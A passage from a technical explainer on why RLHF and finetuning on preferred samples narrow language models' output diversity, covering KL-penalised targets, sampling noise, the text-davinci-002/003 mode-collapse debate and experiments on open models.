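| Best of 16 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 1.67 |
| Tilted, 0/1 reward, β = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 1.37 | 0.33 |
| Tilted, β = 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| Tilted, β = 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Tilted, β = 0.02 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.08 | 2.21 |

At $\beta=0.2$, the RLHF target has higher entropy than the filtered distribution but nearly the same KL divergence from the reference model. At $\beta=0.02$, the RLHF target has almost no entropy. Best-of-16 is narrower than the RLHF target at $\beta=0.1$.

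Repeating best-of-$n$ selection also strengthens it, so the target narrows with each round. If a model imitates the best of $n$ perfectly and developers then take the best of $n$ draws from the new model, the result is the best of $n^2$ draws from the original. Three rounds of best-of-32 are equivalent to choosing the best of 32,768 draws. Repeated filtering at a fixed threshold has no such effect, because every response from a perfectly filtered model already passes. Both methods are called rejection sampling, but their targets can be very different after a few rounds.

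Selection can raise entropy. Suppose the reference model gives one bad answer with probability 0.9 and ten good answers with probability 0.01 each, for an entropy of 0.56 nats. Filtering removes the bad answer and leaves ten equally likely good ones, which raises the entropy to 2.30 nats. With a 0/1 reward and $\beta=0.23$, the target of KL-penalised reinforcement learning gives the bad answer probability 0.10 and each good one 0.09, for an entropy of 2.40 nats. Either kind of training can therefore make a model's outputs more varied if it habitually refuses or repeats a stock error.

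How narrow a target is thus depends on the shape of the reward and the strength of selection, not on the method itself. In practice, though, RLHF usually combines finely graded scores with a small $\beta$, which produces a narrow target, whereas one round of finetuning on preferred samples can raise a response's probability at most $n$-fold, or $1/w$-fold with a threshold. If an RLHF model's outputs are less varied than those of a model finetuned on preferred samples, stronger selection could fully explain the difference, with no contribution from the policy-gradient algorithm.

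## Why do the trained models differ even when the targets agree?

With 0/1 rewards, threshold finetuning and RLHF have the same target in the limit of a weak KL penalty. Comparing them in this case helps separate the effect of the training procedure from that of the strength of selection. The trained models can still differ because the methods sample at different times, treat rejected responses differently, and fit the target in opposite KL directions.

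### The shared first step

With a 0/1 reward and no baseline, the policy gradient gives rejected responses a weight of 0 and accepted ones a weight of 1:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=w_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta^{+}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

Here $w_\theta$ is the current model's success rate on the prompt, and $\pi_\theta^{+}$ is the current model restricted to accepted responses. The right-hand average is the update for supervised finetuning on accepted samples from the current model. At the start of training, the current model is the reference model, so $\pi_\theta^{+}$ is the filtered distribution and both methods change the model in the same direction.

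In the five-response example, the reference probabilities of A to E are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and A, B and C are good. Suppose each response has its own logit, the unnormalised log-probability that a softmax turns into a probability. One policy-gradient step changes the five logits by 0.05, 0.11, 0.09, −0.125 and −0.125 times the step size. Because $w=0.5$, a finetuning step on the filtered distribution changes each logit in the same direction by exactly twice as much.

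The success rate $w_\theta$ matters when training covers many prompts. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta^{+}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=-\log w_\theta$. Finetuning on the same number of accepted samples for each prompt therefore starts by raising the average log success rate, which gives hard prompts more weight, while the policy gradient raises the average success rate itself. If developers instead finetune on every accepted response from a fixed number of draws per prompt, each prompt's weight is proportional to $w_\theta$ and the two average gradients are identical.

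### Fixed and refreshed samples

After the first step, the samples start to matter. Finetuning on a fixed dataset keeps the filtered distribution of the reference model as its target. Huang and colleagues split the loss for such a target into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{filt}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{filt}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta^{+})+\log\frac{1}{w_\theta}$$

Supervised finetuning and the policy gradient both reduce the second term, which falls as the success rate rises. The first term measures how far the model's mix of good responses has moved from the reference model's mix. It starts at zero with a zero gradient, so the two methods agree at first. Once the mix shifts, this term pulls it back toward the reference mix. A policy gradient without a KL penalty has no such term, because its target $\pi_\theta^{+}$ changes with the model.

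In the example, the two methods take the same first step and both approach perfect success, but they end with very different mixes of good responses. B starts out 2.2 times as likely as A. Both methods at first increase that ratio, because B is more common and its logit rises faster. Under exact gradient ascent on the logits, finetuning on the fixed target raises the ratio to about 2.8 when 82 per cent of responses are good, then brings it back towards 2.2. The policy gradient raises it to 3.7 at the same success rate, 5.1 at 90 per cent and about 20 at 99 per cent.

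A KL penalty gives reinforcement learning a fixed target even though the samples keep changing. If B becomes too common relative to the reference model, the penalty on B rises and the ratio moves back. In preferred-sample finetuning, the target moves if developers repeat the process on fresh samples. SuperHF draws a new batch after every training step, so in this respect it is closer to unpenalised reinforcement learning than to one round of finetuning on a stored dataset.

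### Whether expected reward causes collapse by itself

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes B's growing lead to the objective. The paper treats a model as a softmax over complete outcomes and follows exact gradient ascent in continuous time. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage (its reward minus the current average reward), the odds of two outcomes change as

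$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j$$

Each outcome's advantage is multiplied by its probability, so the more common of two equally good outcomes gains probability faster. This increases its lead, which speeds up its growth further. The paper concludes that maximising expected reward inevitably leads to collapse at an exponential rate, whatever the optimisation algorithm.

Huang and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict this. An ideal update, which chooses from all possible distributions the one that maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the current model, multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded responses by the same factor. After a thousand such updates, B would still be exactly 2.2 times as likely as A.

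The results are compatible because the ideal update measures step size by the divergence between the old and new distributions, while plain gradient ascent measures it by how far the logits move. Changing a rare outcome's logit barely affects the expected reward, so gradient ascent gives rare outcomes small updates. An algorithm that corrects for this, such as the natural gradient, preserves the odds between equally good outcomes. The drift therefore comes from combining expected reward with gradient ascent on logits, so the claim about every optimisation algorithm is too strong. The paper's own abstract describes the log odds as changing linearly with the difference in reward, which would mean no drift between outcomes with equal reward.

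The exponential rate also needs correcting. With equal 0/1 rewards, both advantages are $1-w$, so the log odds change at the rate $(p_i-p_j)(1-w)$, which shrinks as the model improves. This slows the drift but doesn't stop it. In the five-response example, B's probability still tends to 1 with unlimited training, but the odds grow only as a power of training time. Stopping at 90 per cent success preserves far more of the mix than stopping at 99 per cent.

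The paper says its equation holds with KL regularisation as long as the objective remains expected return. But a KL penalty changes the objective. With the penalty, the tilted distribution is the only mixed distribution at which training can stop changing the model, and there the odds between equally good responses are the same as in the reference model.

When rewards are unequal, a common second-best response can temporarily gain probability relative to the best one. If A, B and C score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, the product of probability and advantage is 0.056 for A and 0.101 for B, so B gains on A although A is better. Exact gradient ascent would eventually reverse this, because B's advantage vanishes as the average reward nears 0.9, while A's stays at about 0.1. But a real run draws a limited number of samples, so if A has become rare enough, the model may never produce it again.

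The paper tests equal rewards on a small grid with two end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Training used GRPO with an entropy bonus. The model reached both end points early in training, but by the end nearly all its samples went to the first. If all paths were equally likely, that end point would get only five sixths of the samples. The experiment therefore shows that the more common of two equally rewarded outcomes came to dominate, but it doesn't separate the drift in the equation from the effect of noisy sampling, which can also eliminate the rarer outcome.

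### Reinforcing what the model already does

In the forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn object that policy gradients allow one kind of event to produce unlimited reinforcement. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The baseline is a running estimate of the reward with a learning rate of 1, so after each episode it equals the reward just received. After four episodes (wedding, party, party, wedding), the probability of "wedding" has risen from 0.50 to 0.88. Every further alternation raises it again.

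A commenter blamed the learning rate for the oscillating estimate and said that collapse usually comes from too little exploration. The commenter is right about the oscillation, but even an exact baseline wouldn't stop the reinforcement. If "wedding" has probability $p$, its exact advantage is $0.5(1-p)$, which is positive until $p$ reaches 1. Cross-entropy training on a fixed dataset stops changing a response's probability once it equals the response's share of the data, but a policy gradient without a penalty stops only when every response the model still gives gets the same reward.

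This makes the post's argument strongest where small differences in reward don't reflect real differences in quality. Its experiment can't show how much that matters for language models. In it, a three-layer transformer trained with PPO played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move and quickly settled on alternating between cooperation and defection. Alternating was the best strategy available, so PPO did what the objective rewards, and there were no equally good strategies it could have eliminated. Turner says in a footnote that later empirical evidence made him think RLHF is less responsible for mode collapse in language models, although he stands by the theory under its assumptions.

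### The role of rejected samples

Preferred-sample finetuning discards bad responses, while reinforcement learning with a baseline makes them less likely. But a baseline doesn't change the average gradient, so this isn't a basic difference in what the model learns. With 0/1 rewards, a baseline of 0 trains only on accepted responses and a baseline of 1 trains only on rejected ones, with a weight of −1, but the average update is the same.

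That equality requires fresh samples from the current model. On a stored dataset, training could forever keep lowering the same rejected response's log-probability, which has no lower limit. In reinforcement learning, the model rarely samples a response that has become very unlikely, so training rarely lowers its probability further.

Single updates on failures and successes also have different side effects. In the five-response example, a step that lowers D raises the logits of A, B, C and E by 0.10, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.25 times the step size. The most likely alternatives gain most, including E, which is also a bad response. A step that raises an accepted response lowers the logits of the others, and lowers the most likely ones most. Updates on failures sharpen the rest of the distribution, while updates on successes flatten it, and the two effects balance only over many samples.

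Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces noise in the update. Suppose a model samples four answers to an easy prompt and all four are correct. Training on accepted samples gives each answer a weight of 1, so the update favours the four wordings that happened to come up. Subtracting the average reward gives each answer a weight of 0, so the model does not change.

Huang and colleagues found that baselines of this kind reduce the loss of entropy. One test trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small open model, for 1,200 steps on grade-school mathematics problems, with four answers per problem. Wrong answers received negative rewards even in runs without a baseline, so the result supports the benefit of less noise but doesn't compare training on successes alone with training on both successes and failures. Each configuration had only one random seed.

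### Entropy loss from sampling noise

Huang and colleagues show why noise in the updates can narrow a model even if it averages out. They study iterative self-distillation, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own samples with no selection. The average gradient is zero because the model already matches the distribution it samples from. But any finite batch over-represents some responses, training on it makes those responses slightly more likely, and the next batch comes from the altered model.

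For example, a model might start with two equally likely responses, which gives it an entropy of 1 bit. A noisy update then changes the probabilities to either 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.4 and 0.6, with equal chance. Each response's probability still averages 0.5, but the entropy falls to 0.97 bits in both cases. Later updates don't tend to restore the even split, because the model's next samples come from the uneven one.

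The theorem generalises this with a condition. Let $\eta$ be the step size, $m$ the number of samples in a batch and $F$ the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the gradient varies between samples. If the entropy, as a function of the model's parameters, is concave along every possible update, with a curvature of at least $\mu\ge 0$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi_{k+1})\big]\;\le\;H(\pi_k)-\frac{\mu\,\eta^2}{2m}\,\mathrm{tr}\,F$$

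where $\pi_k$ is the model after $k$ steps. Larger batches reduce the guaranteed loss, and a larger step size increases it with the square.

The concavity condition matters because entropy is always concave in the probabilities but not always in the parameters. With two responses and one logit for the difference between them, entropy is concave in the logit only while the more likely response has a probability below about 0.82. Above that, small noise in the logit raises the expected entropy. Many tokens in ordinary text are more predictable than that, so the condition could easily fail in a language model. Huang and colleagues assume the condition for their theorem and don't derive it for real networks. Their conclusion that entropy must fall in the long run therefore rests on experiments as well as the proof.

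The most telling experiment reverses the reward, so that every sampled response gets −1. The theorem again predicts a fall in entropy, because the average gradient is still zero and the noise is the same size, even though the most likely responses receive the most punishment. Suppose a model gives two responses with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and each update uses a step size of 1 on the logit. Seven times in ten, the model draws the common response, and lowering its probability raises the entropy from 0.88 to 0.95 bits. Three times in ten, it draws the rare response, and lowering its probability reduces the entropy to 0.67 bits. The average entropy after one update is 0.86 bits, slightly lower than before.

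Huang and colleagues ran both versions on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, using grade-school mathematics problems and plain gradient descent. Entropy fell over time in both. With the reversed reward, entropy rose slightly at most steps, but occasional large drops outweighed these increases, as the theory predicts. These runs also used one seed each, but they are evidence against the common explanation that entropy falls simply because training reinforces the most likely responses, since entropy also fell when training did the opposite.

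The same mechanism applies to repeated preferred-sample finetuning, which becomes iterative self-distillation once nearly every response passes the filter. In the extreme case where a model exactly imitates its $N$ accepted responses to a prompt in each round, the chance that two good responses differ is multiplied on average by $1-1/N$ per round. With eight accepted responses, five rounds roughly halve it. A, which makes up a fifth of the good responses, has a 17 per cent chance of being absent from the first eight, and exact imitation would then eliminate it permanently.

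Real models lose less, because they generalise across prompts and training stops well short of exact imitation. Resetting the parameters before each round, as STaR and ReST-EM do, doesn't remove the problem if the samples still come from the latest model. A single round on samples from the reference model has sampling noise too, but the noise can't accumulate.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can be less affected by this noise. At the tilted distribution, the reward minus the KL penalty is the same for every response, so if the baseline equals that value, every update is zero whichever responses the model samples. Several rounds of finetuning on small batches could therefore lose more diversity through noise than RLHF with a well-estimated baseline and an effective KL penalty.

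### Models that cannot represent the target

So far we have assumed that the model can represent any distribution over responses. Dymetman argues that a language model, which has a fixed architecture and produces one token at a time, may be unable to represent the filtered distribution. Earlier work has proved that for some simple checks, no standard model of this kind can match it. Even a rule such as "the text must contain a certain word" may be too hard, because the model must adjust its probabilities at every token to keep the reference proportions among all texts that will eventually contain the word. Memorising one valid text is much easier, because the model only has to give the right token a high probability at each position.

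When the target is out of reach, the direction of the KL divergence decides which errors are cheap. The reverse KL from any ordinary model to the filtered distribution is infinite, because the model always gives bad responses some probability and the target gives them none. Reinforcement learning therefore fits the tilted distribution. For two models $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that produce good responses with probabilities $\mu$ and $\mu'$, Dymetman derives

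$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_\beta)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,p_\beta)=\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]-\frac{\mu-\mu'}{\beta}$$

As $\beta$ shrinks, the last term grows without limit while the bracket stays the same. When $\beta$ is small enough, even a small advantage in validity therefore outweighs any loss of coverage. In the five-response example, the divergence from the reference is only 1.61 nats larger for a model that always answers A than for the filtered distribution. At $\beta=0.02$, a model that keeps the right mix of good responses but gives bad ones 3.5 per cent of the time does about as badly as one that always answers A.

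Dymetman compares two imperfect models for the same example. One has nearly the right mix but gives bad responses 7 per cent of the time. The other gives bad responses only 2 per cent of the time, but answers C in 88 per cent of cases. When $\beta$ is below about 0.064, the second model scores better. So if a model can't reduce its bad responses without making its responses less varied, a weak penalty favours less variety.

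A toy experiment shows the process. Each text is three tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of three, so there are 27 possible texts. A text is valid if its first and last tokens are equal, and about 35 per cent of the reference model's outputs are valid. The trained model chooses the third token based only on the second. It can always produce valid output by repeating one token, but it can't reproduce the reference model's mix of all nine valid texts. Dymetman calculated every gradient exactly, which rules out sampling noise.

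| Penalty strength β | Entropy of trained model (nats) | Commonest outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000: 37%, the rest spread over many texts |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000: 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000: 99.6% |

The filtered distribution has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. At $\beta=0.2$ the tilted target is already almost 99 per cent valid and includes all nine valid texts in their reference proportions, so the target doesn't explain the collapse. Eight different random reference models gave the same pattern.

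Preferred-sample finetuning fits the same limited model to the filtered distribution by forward KL, which preserves much more coverage. The forward KL from the filtered distribution is about 1.0 nats, compared with 6.3 for the most collapsed reinforcement learning result. But only 39 per cent of the outputs are valid, which is barely more than before training and too few for most developers to release the model, however varied its outputs. Forward KL heavily penalises missing a good response, so the limited model covers the good responses even when that means producing many bad ones.

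Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction, without a formal guarantee. A large transformer can look back at the first token, so the restriction that causes the toy result doesn't carry over directly, and nobody can tell from this experiment how badly a real model misses its target. A further test complicates the explanation. When Dymetman let the third token depend on both earlier ones, the model could represent the filtered distribution exactly, but it still collapsed when trained with a very weak penalty. The steep early gain in validity took the model to a narrow solution before it could spread out. Starting from a model trained with a moderate penalty reduced the collapse substantially.

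### When forward KL covers and reverse KL seeks modes

When a model can't match the target, as in the toy experiment, forward KL favours covering the target while reverse KL favours its modes, the peaks where probability concentrates. Researchers often summarise the difference between the two divergences this way, but both have the same optimum when the model can match the target, and neither prefers fewer modes. Dymetman's second test shows that even a model able to match the target can collapse because of the route training takes, so an observed collapse doesn't prove that reverse KL's preference for a narrow fit caused it.

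Minimizing forward KL also trains a model to cover only what is in its target, so a model that fits best-of-16 winners perfectly is as narrow as the best-of-16 distribution. Over repeated rounds, the target loses any good response that drops out of the accepted samples.

Sampling noise can make the forward direction disturb a model more than the reverse direction, even though the reverse is supposedly the mode-seeking one. Huang and colleagues compared the two in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher and both directions have the same target. The forward version is supervised finetuning on the teacher's outputs. In the reverse version, called on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and training compares its probabilities with the teacher's. When student and teacher are identical, every reverse update is exactly zero, while the forward updates still vary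 with the sampled text.

The noise is worse in the reverse direction when the student is far from the target, because the student can write text to which its teacher assigns almost no probability, making the logarithm of the probability ratio very large. Huang and colleagues tested this by measuring accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with one seed per run. When the teachers were slightly further-trained versions of the student, the reverse method beat finetuning, the forward method, by 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the student and a much stronger teacher, finetuning raised average accuracy from 15 to 47 per cent, while the reverse method lowered it to 3 per cent. These results concern imitation of a teacher and include no measure of diversity, but they show that, with the same target, the gap between the starting model and the target can decide which KL direction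 trains well.

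## What did OpenAI's GPT-3 models trained each way show?

Much of the early debate about the two methods concerned two commercial models that OpenAI released in 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Users could send the same prompt to both and see the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens, so a comparison looked easy. Four models matter here:

| Model | Training |
|---|---|
| davinci | Pretraining only (the original GPT-3) |
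| code-davinci-002 | Pretraining only; the base model for the two below |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME: supervised finetuning on human demonstrations and samples rated 7 out of 7 |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning (PPO) against a reward model |

### Near-certain answers from text-davinci-002

In November 2022 janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, reported that text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer each time it was asked the same question, even when many answers were possible. janus called this mode collapse and blamed RLHF.

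One test asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. With other wordings, text-davinci-002's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability anywhere from about 10 to 70 per cent, so the degree of collapse varied widely. An even choice among 101 integers has an entropy of 6.66 bits. If one integer has a probability of 70 per cent and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.87 bits. At 10 per cent it is 6.45 bits, which is close to the entropy of an even choice.

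The form of the prompt also mattered. When janus had text-davinci-002 imitate a Python interpreter running a random-number function, its choices were more even than davinci's. So the finetuned model could still spread its probability, but often didn't when asked a question in ordinary language.

The question "Are bugs real?" produced a similar result in whole sentences. text-davinci-002 answered that there is no one answer, and gave many of the tokens in its answer a probability above 99 per cent. janus then changed parts of the answer and had the model continue from there, always taking the most likely token. After several quite different edits, the answer still ended by leaving it to the individual to decide whether bugs are real.

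Some readers suggested that finetuning had merely acted like a lower temperature. janus tested this by raising the temperature. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense, though it stayed close to the usual answer until the first nonsensical word. To see how this can happen, suppose one token has a probability of 99 per cent, one sensible alternative has 1 per cent, and each of 50,000 nonsensical tokens has one in a billion. At temperature 1.9, the alternative rises only to about 4 per cent, while the nonsensical tokens together reach 46 per cent. Once training has made the sensible alternatives rare enough, raising the temperature can't bring them back without also bringing in nonsense.

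### The correction

Before OpenAI released text-davinci-003, janus learned from several sources that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus added a correction and removed the words "due to RLHF" from the title, but left the observations unchanged.

The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI's InstructGPT announcement named RLHF as the technique behind the new models. A side note explained that the versions available to customers used the same feedback data but a "similar but slightly different" training method. OpenAI later identified this method as FeedME in an index of its models. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* also distinguishes the supervised text-davinci-002 from the PPO-trained text-davinci-003. In a 2025 forum thread, *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*, one participant accuses OpenAI of lying about its research, and another replies that the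 company made no explicitly false claim but that its documentation was easy to misread.

The correction raises the question of how FeedME could produce a preference for 97, which selecting samples by rating doesn't explain well. If labellers rate every integer equally, a model that fitted the filtered distribution perfectly would choose integers as evenly as the models that supplied the samples.

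The preference could instead have come from those models, from the human demonstrations, or from a few examples that happened to contain the same number. Repeated training on a small dataset would make the last explanation more likely. In the InstructGPT project, the supervised models began to overfit after one pass through the data, but OpenAI kept training them because their outputs continued to score better. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it did the same with FeedME.

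A commenter on janus's post offered another explanation: for most questions, labellers rate the model's most likely answer highest, so finetuning teaches the model to give that answer every time, and it then does the same on questions where variety would be better. This explanation fits the model's answers to "Are bugs real?" better than its choices of integers, because text-davinci-002's order of preference among integers seemed unrelated to that of either base model.

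### Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003

In early 2023, other researchers at Conjecture compared the models and concluded that the collapse was more common in text-davinci-002 than in text-davinci-003. They used five prompts that called for a random number: two of janus's, a third in question-and-answer form, one that imitated a Python session, and one that imitated a shell command. For each prompt, they estimated the entropy of the next token from the reported probabilities.

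OpenAI's interface didn't report the probability of every token, so the researchers also calculated the highest possible entropy by assuming the unreported probability was spread evenly. If a fifth of the probability is unreported, it could add anywhere from zero to about 3 bits of entropy, depending on how it is spread over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

On janus's first prompt, text-davinci-003 didn't collapse to 97, but text-davinci-002 collapsed on both of janus's prompts. On the third prompt, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three models, but this comparison is weak because text-davinci-002 seemed not to answer with a number. Across the other four prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the finetuned models.

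The first version of the comparison used davinci as the base model. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI had built both finetuned models from code-davinci-002, so the researchers added that model to the comparison. The overall result stayed much the same, but there was no longer a prompt on which the base model's entropy was far below the other models'.

The researchers also checked another of janus's examples, a story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot. In text-davinci-002's versions, the narrator kept leaving after a few lines. Six of davinci's ten samples ended in much the same way, which suggests that the prompt itself leads to this ending. But the researchers drew these samples at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model's output more repetitive.

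It was also hard to give all the models the same task. When another user asked them for the roll of a six-sided die, text-davinci-002 put more than 73 per cent of the probability on 6. text-davinci-003 put almost none on any number from 1 to 6, favouring a letter X or a blank to fill in. Its entropy on that token would therefore measure how it formats the answer rather than how evenly it spreads probability over the six numbers.

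Hopkins and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* that language models generally struggle to sample from simple distributions, so an uneven choice of integers is also not, by itself, a sign of RLHF or FeedME. The evidence for an effect of training is the difference between a finetuned model and its own base model.

### The KL penalty as an explanation

The Conjecture researchers suggested that the KL penalty, which supervised finetuning usually lacks, had protected text-davinci-003. They also cited a bound on how much the entropies of two distributions can differ when the KL divergence between them is small, but warned that it might be too loose to matter in practice. The bound is loose, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, standard inequalities allow the entropy of the next token to change by as much as 2 bits when the KL divergence is only 0.02 nats.

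Suppose the reference model gives each of the 101 integers equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.05. If the reward model scores 97 0.27 points above every other integer, the tilted distribution gives 97 a probability of about 70 per cent. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 0.27 means that 57 per cent of judges would prefer 97 to any other given integer. A typical KL penalty therefore can't prevent this kind of collapse if the reward model scores one integer even slightly above the rest. text-davinci-003 may have avoided it because its reward model scored the integers almost equally.

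The explanation also depends on which model the penalty measures distance from. In InstructGPT, this was the supervised model, not the pretrained one, so if the supervised model already favours 97, the penalty helps preserve that preference. The absence of a "97" collapse in text-davinci-003 is therefore as much evidence about its unknown starting model as about reinforcement learning.

### Poetry and the limits of token entropy

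Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who had experimented with GPT-3's poetry since its release, replied that text-davinci-003 was clearly the narrower of the two. Gwern had spent several hours generating Japanese waka verse with both. text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics and switched forms, while text-davinci-003 produced no usable poems because everything read like a greeting card. Gwern ranked davinci as the most varied, then text-davinci-002, then text-davinci-003, but acknowledged that davinci might not be a fair comparison. text-davinci-002 could also be bland by default, but Gwern found it much easier to steer with a different prompt or a few examples.

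Gwern also objected that next-token entropy can stay high even when every story ends the same way. For example, an OpenAI model trained on a sentiment reward always ended its stories in a wedding party. Gwern proposed comparing embeddings of whole texts instead.

One of the Conjecture researchers answered that the comparison wasn't meant to show that mode collapse didn't exist, and agreed that it was hard to measure. The researcher had already tried OpenAI's embeddings, but they placed similar completions far apart. The researcher also doubted that RLHF needed special measures to prevent collapse, citing a passing remark in an Anthropic paper that the KL penalty might be irrelevant. If that is right, it weakens the group's own explanation of why text-davinci-003 kept its entropy. Gwern replied that OpenAI had also mixed ordinary pretraining text into its reinforcement learning, which has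 much the same effect as a KL penalty. The group later added a note that GPT-4's calibration results were a case of RLHF lowering entropy.

Gwern's objection to token entropy is sound, so the integer tests can't settle whether text-davinci-003's poems were more alike. But the poetry evidence is one experienced user's impressions, without a count or a blind comparison. By contrast, one commenter in the forum discussion of *thoughts on the impact of rlhf research* compared the two models head-to-head on similar tasks and described the qualitative difference as modest. In a later essay, *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern says that both RLHF and instruction tuning reduce variety.

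### Stories from three GPT-3 models

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) examined 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models. The oldest, davinci-instruct-beta, had only supervised instruction tuning. The second was text-davinci-003. The third, gpt-3.5-turbo, had further training for conversation and was used in the free version of ChatGPT. The study didn't include text-davinci-002, so it can't compare FeedME with PPO.

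The prompts asked each model to write stories as writers who differed in education, sexual orientation, ethnicity and gender, for different readers and in different genres. Combining these attributes with two phrasings of the request gave 1,458 prompts, and each model wrote one story per prompt at temperature 1. The experiment therefore measured across-input diversity but not per-input diversity.

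Hamilton used BERTopic, a program that groups texts with similar content and lists each group's typical words. It sorted stories from gpt-3.5-turbo into many recognisable groups, such as one with the words "kofi, tree, village, man", but found no coherent topic for most stories from the other two models. Finding more topics was a sign of repetition here, because BERTopic identifies a topic only when several stories share it. The names Amara, Rachel and Mary also recurred more often in gpt-3.5-turbo's stories than in the other models' stories, whichever author the prompt described.

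Hamilton writes in the abstract that successive versions of GPT-3 had "increasing degrees" of mode collapse, but the results show a clear change only at gpt-3.5-turbo. text-davinci-003, the first of the three models to be trained with reinforcement learning, did not clearly differ from the model with supervised tuning alone. This is evidence against the idea that adding PPO is enough to make stories visibly repetitive. PPO could still have a smaller effect, because rambling or incoherent stories can also share few topics, and Hamilton didn't score quality separately.

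Later models also overuse stock names and settings. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examines 20,000 stories from four current models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Of these, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of 11 words, including character names, places and professions. In the public post-training data for the Allen Institute's OLMo 3, 3,053 of 78,958 stories, about 4 per cent, contained one of them. Imitating the frequencies in the training data would not produce such a large share, but the paper doesn't isolate which training step did.

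Models can be more varied when they continue a story someone else began. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) found that repeated continuations were diverse for most of the models it tested, with exceptions such as Gemini-3-flash. The two results are compatible because the opening already supplies the names and setting, for which a model would otherwise make its usual choices.

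### Other differences between the two models

OpenAI didn't publish the training data for text-davinci-002 or text-davinci-003, and noted in its documentation that models trained with the same method might have used different data. So any difference between the two could come from new prompts, demonstrations or ratings as well as from PPO. With only one model per method, nobody can tell how much the result would change if OpenAI repeated the training.

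Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, said the FeedME samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with "probably very few samples from base models if any". He didn't say how OpenAI had trained those models. If some were RLHF models that already gave repetitive answers, supervised finetuning might only have copied a collapse that reinforcement learning had caused. The Conjecture researchers thought text-davinci-003 was evidence against this, since it was an RLHF model that didn't collapse to 97. But OpenAI released it after text-davinci-002, so it is weak evidence about the older models that supplied the samples.

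text-davinci-003's own history is equally unclear. OpenAI may have started PPO from a model finetuned only on human demonstrations, or from one that had also gone through FeedME. In the second case, its greeting-card verse would be the product of both methods in sequence.

text-davinci-002 is still good evidence that supervised finetuning on highly rated text can leave a model with a sharp collapse, even when the last training step involves no reinforcement learning. Ranking the two methods is a harder problem. It would require training both from the same reference model, on the same prompts and ratings, and comparing the results at a similar average quality.

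## What do controlled experiments find about diversity?

With open models, researchers can hold the base model and the test prompts fixed and measure diversity before and after each stage of training. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Measurements on open models show that PPO and supervised finetuning can both make a model's responses much less varied, and that supervised finetuning sometimes has the larger effect. But the best-known experiments finetune on text written by people or other models, so they are weaker evidence about finetuning on a model's own preferred samples.

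### PPO on a summarisation model

Kirk and colleagues finetuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, to imitate the summaries that came with a large set of Reddit posts. They then trained it further with PPO for 750 steps of 256 samples each, using a reward model fitted to human comparisons of summaries. Because PPO started from the supervised model, the differences between the two models come from reinforcement learning. The supervised model never learned from the human comparisons, so the experiment doesn't test two ways of using the same preference data.

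The RLHF model's 16 summaries of the same post were much less varied than the supervised model's, in both wording (distinct n-grams) and meaning (embedding distance). The study gives these results in bar charts without exact values, and the error bars show variation across posts, not across repeated training runs. Entailment-based diversity didn't differ meaningfully between the two models. Faithful summaries of one post seldom contradict each other, so this measure may have had little room to fall.

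The loss of diversity across inputs was much smaller. Kirk and colleagues interpret this loss as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's responses to different inputs more alike, the kind of collapse janus had described. The same pattern appeared in OPT, another family of open models, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

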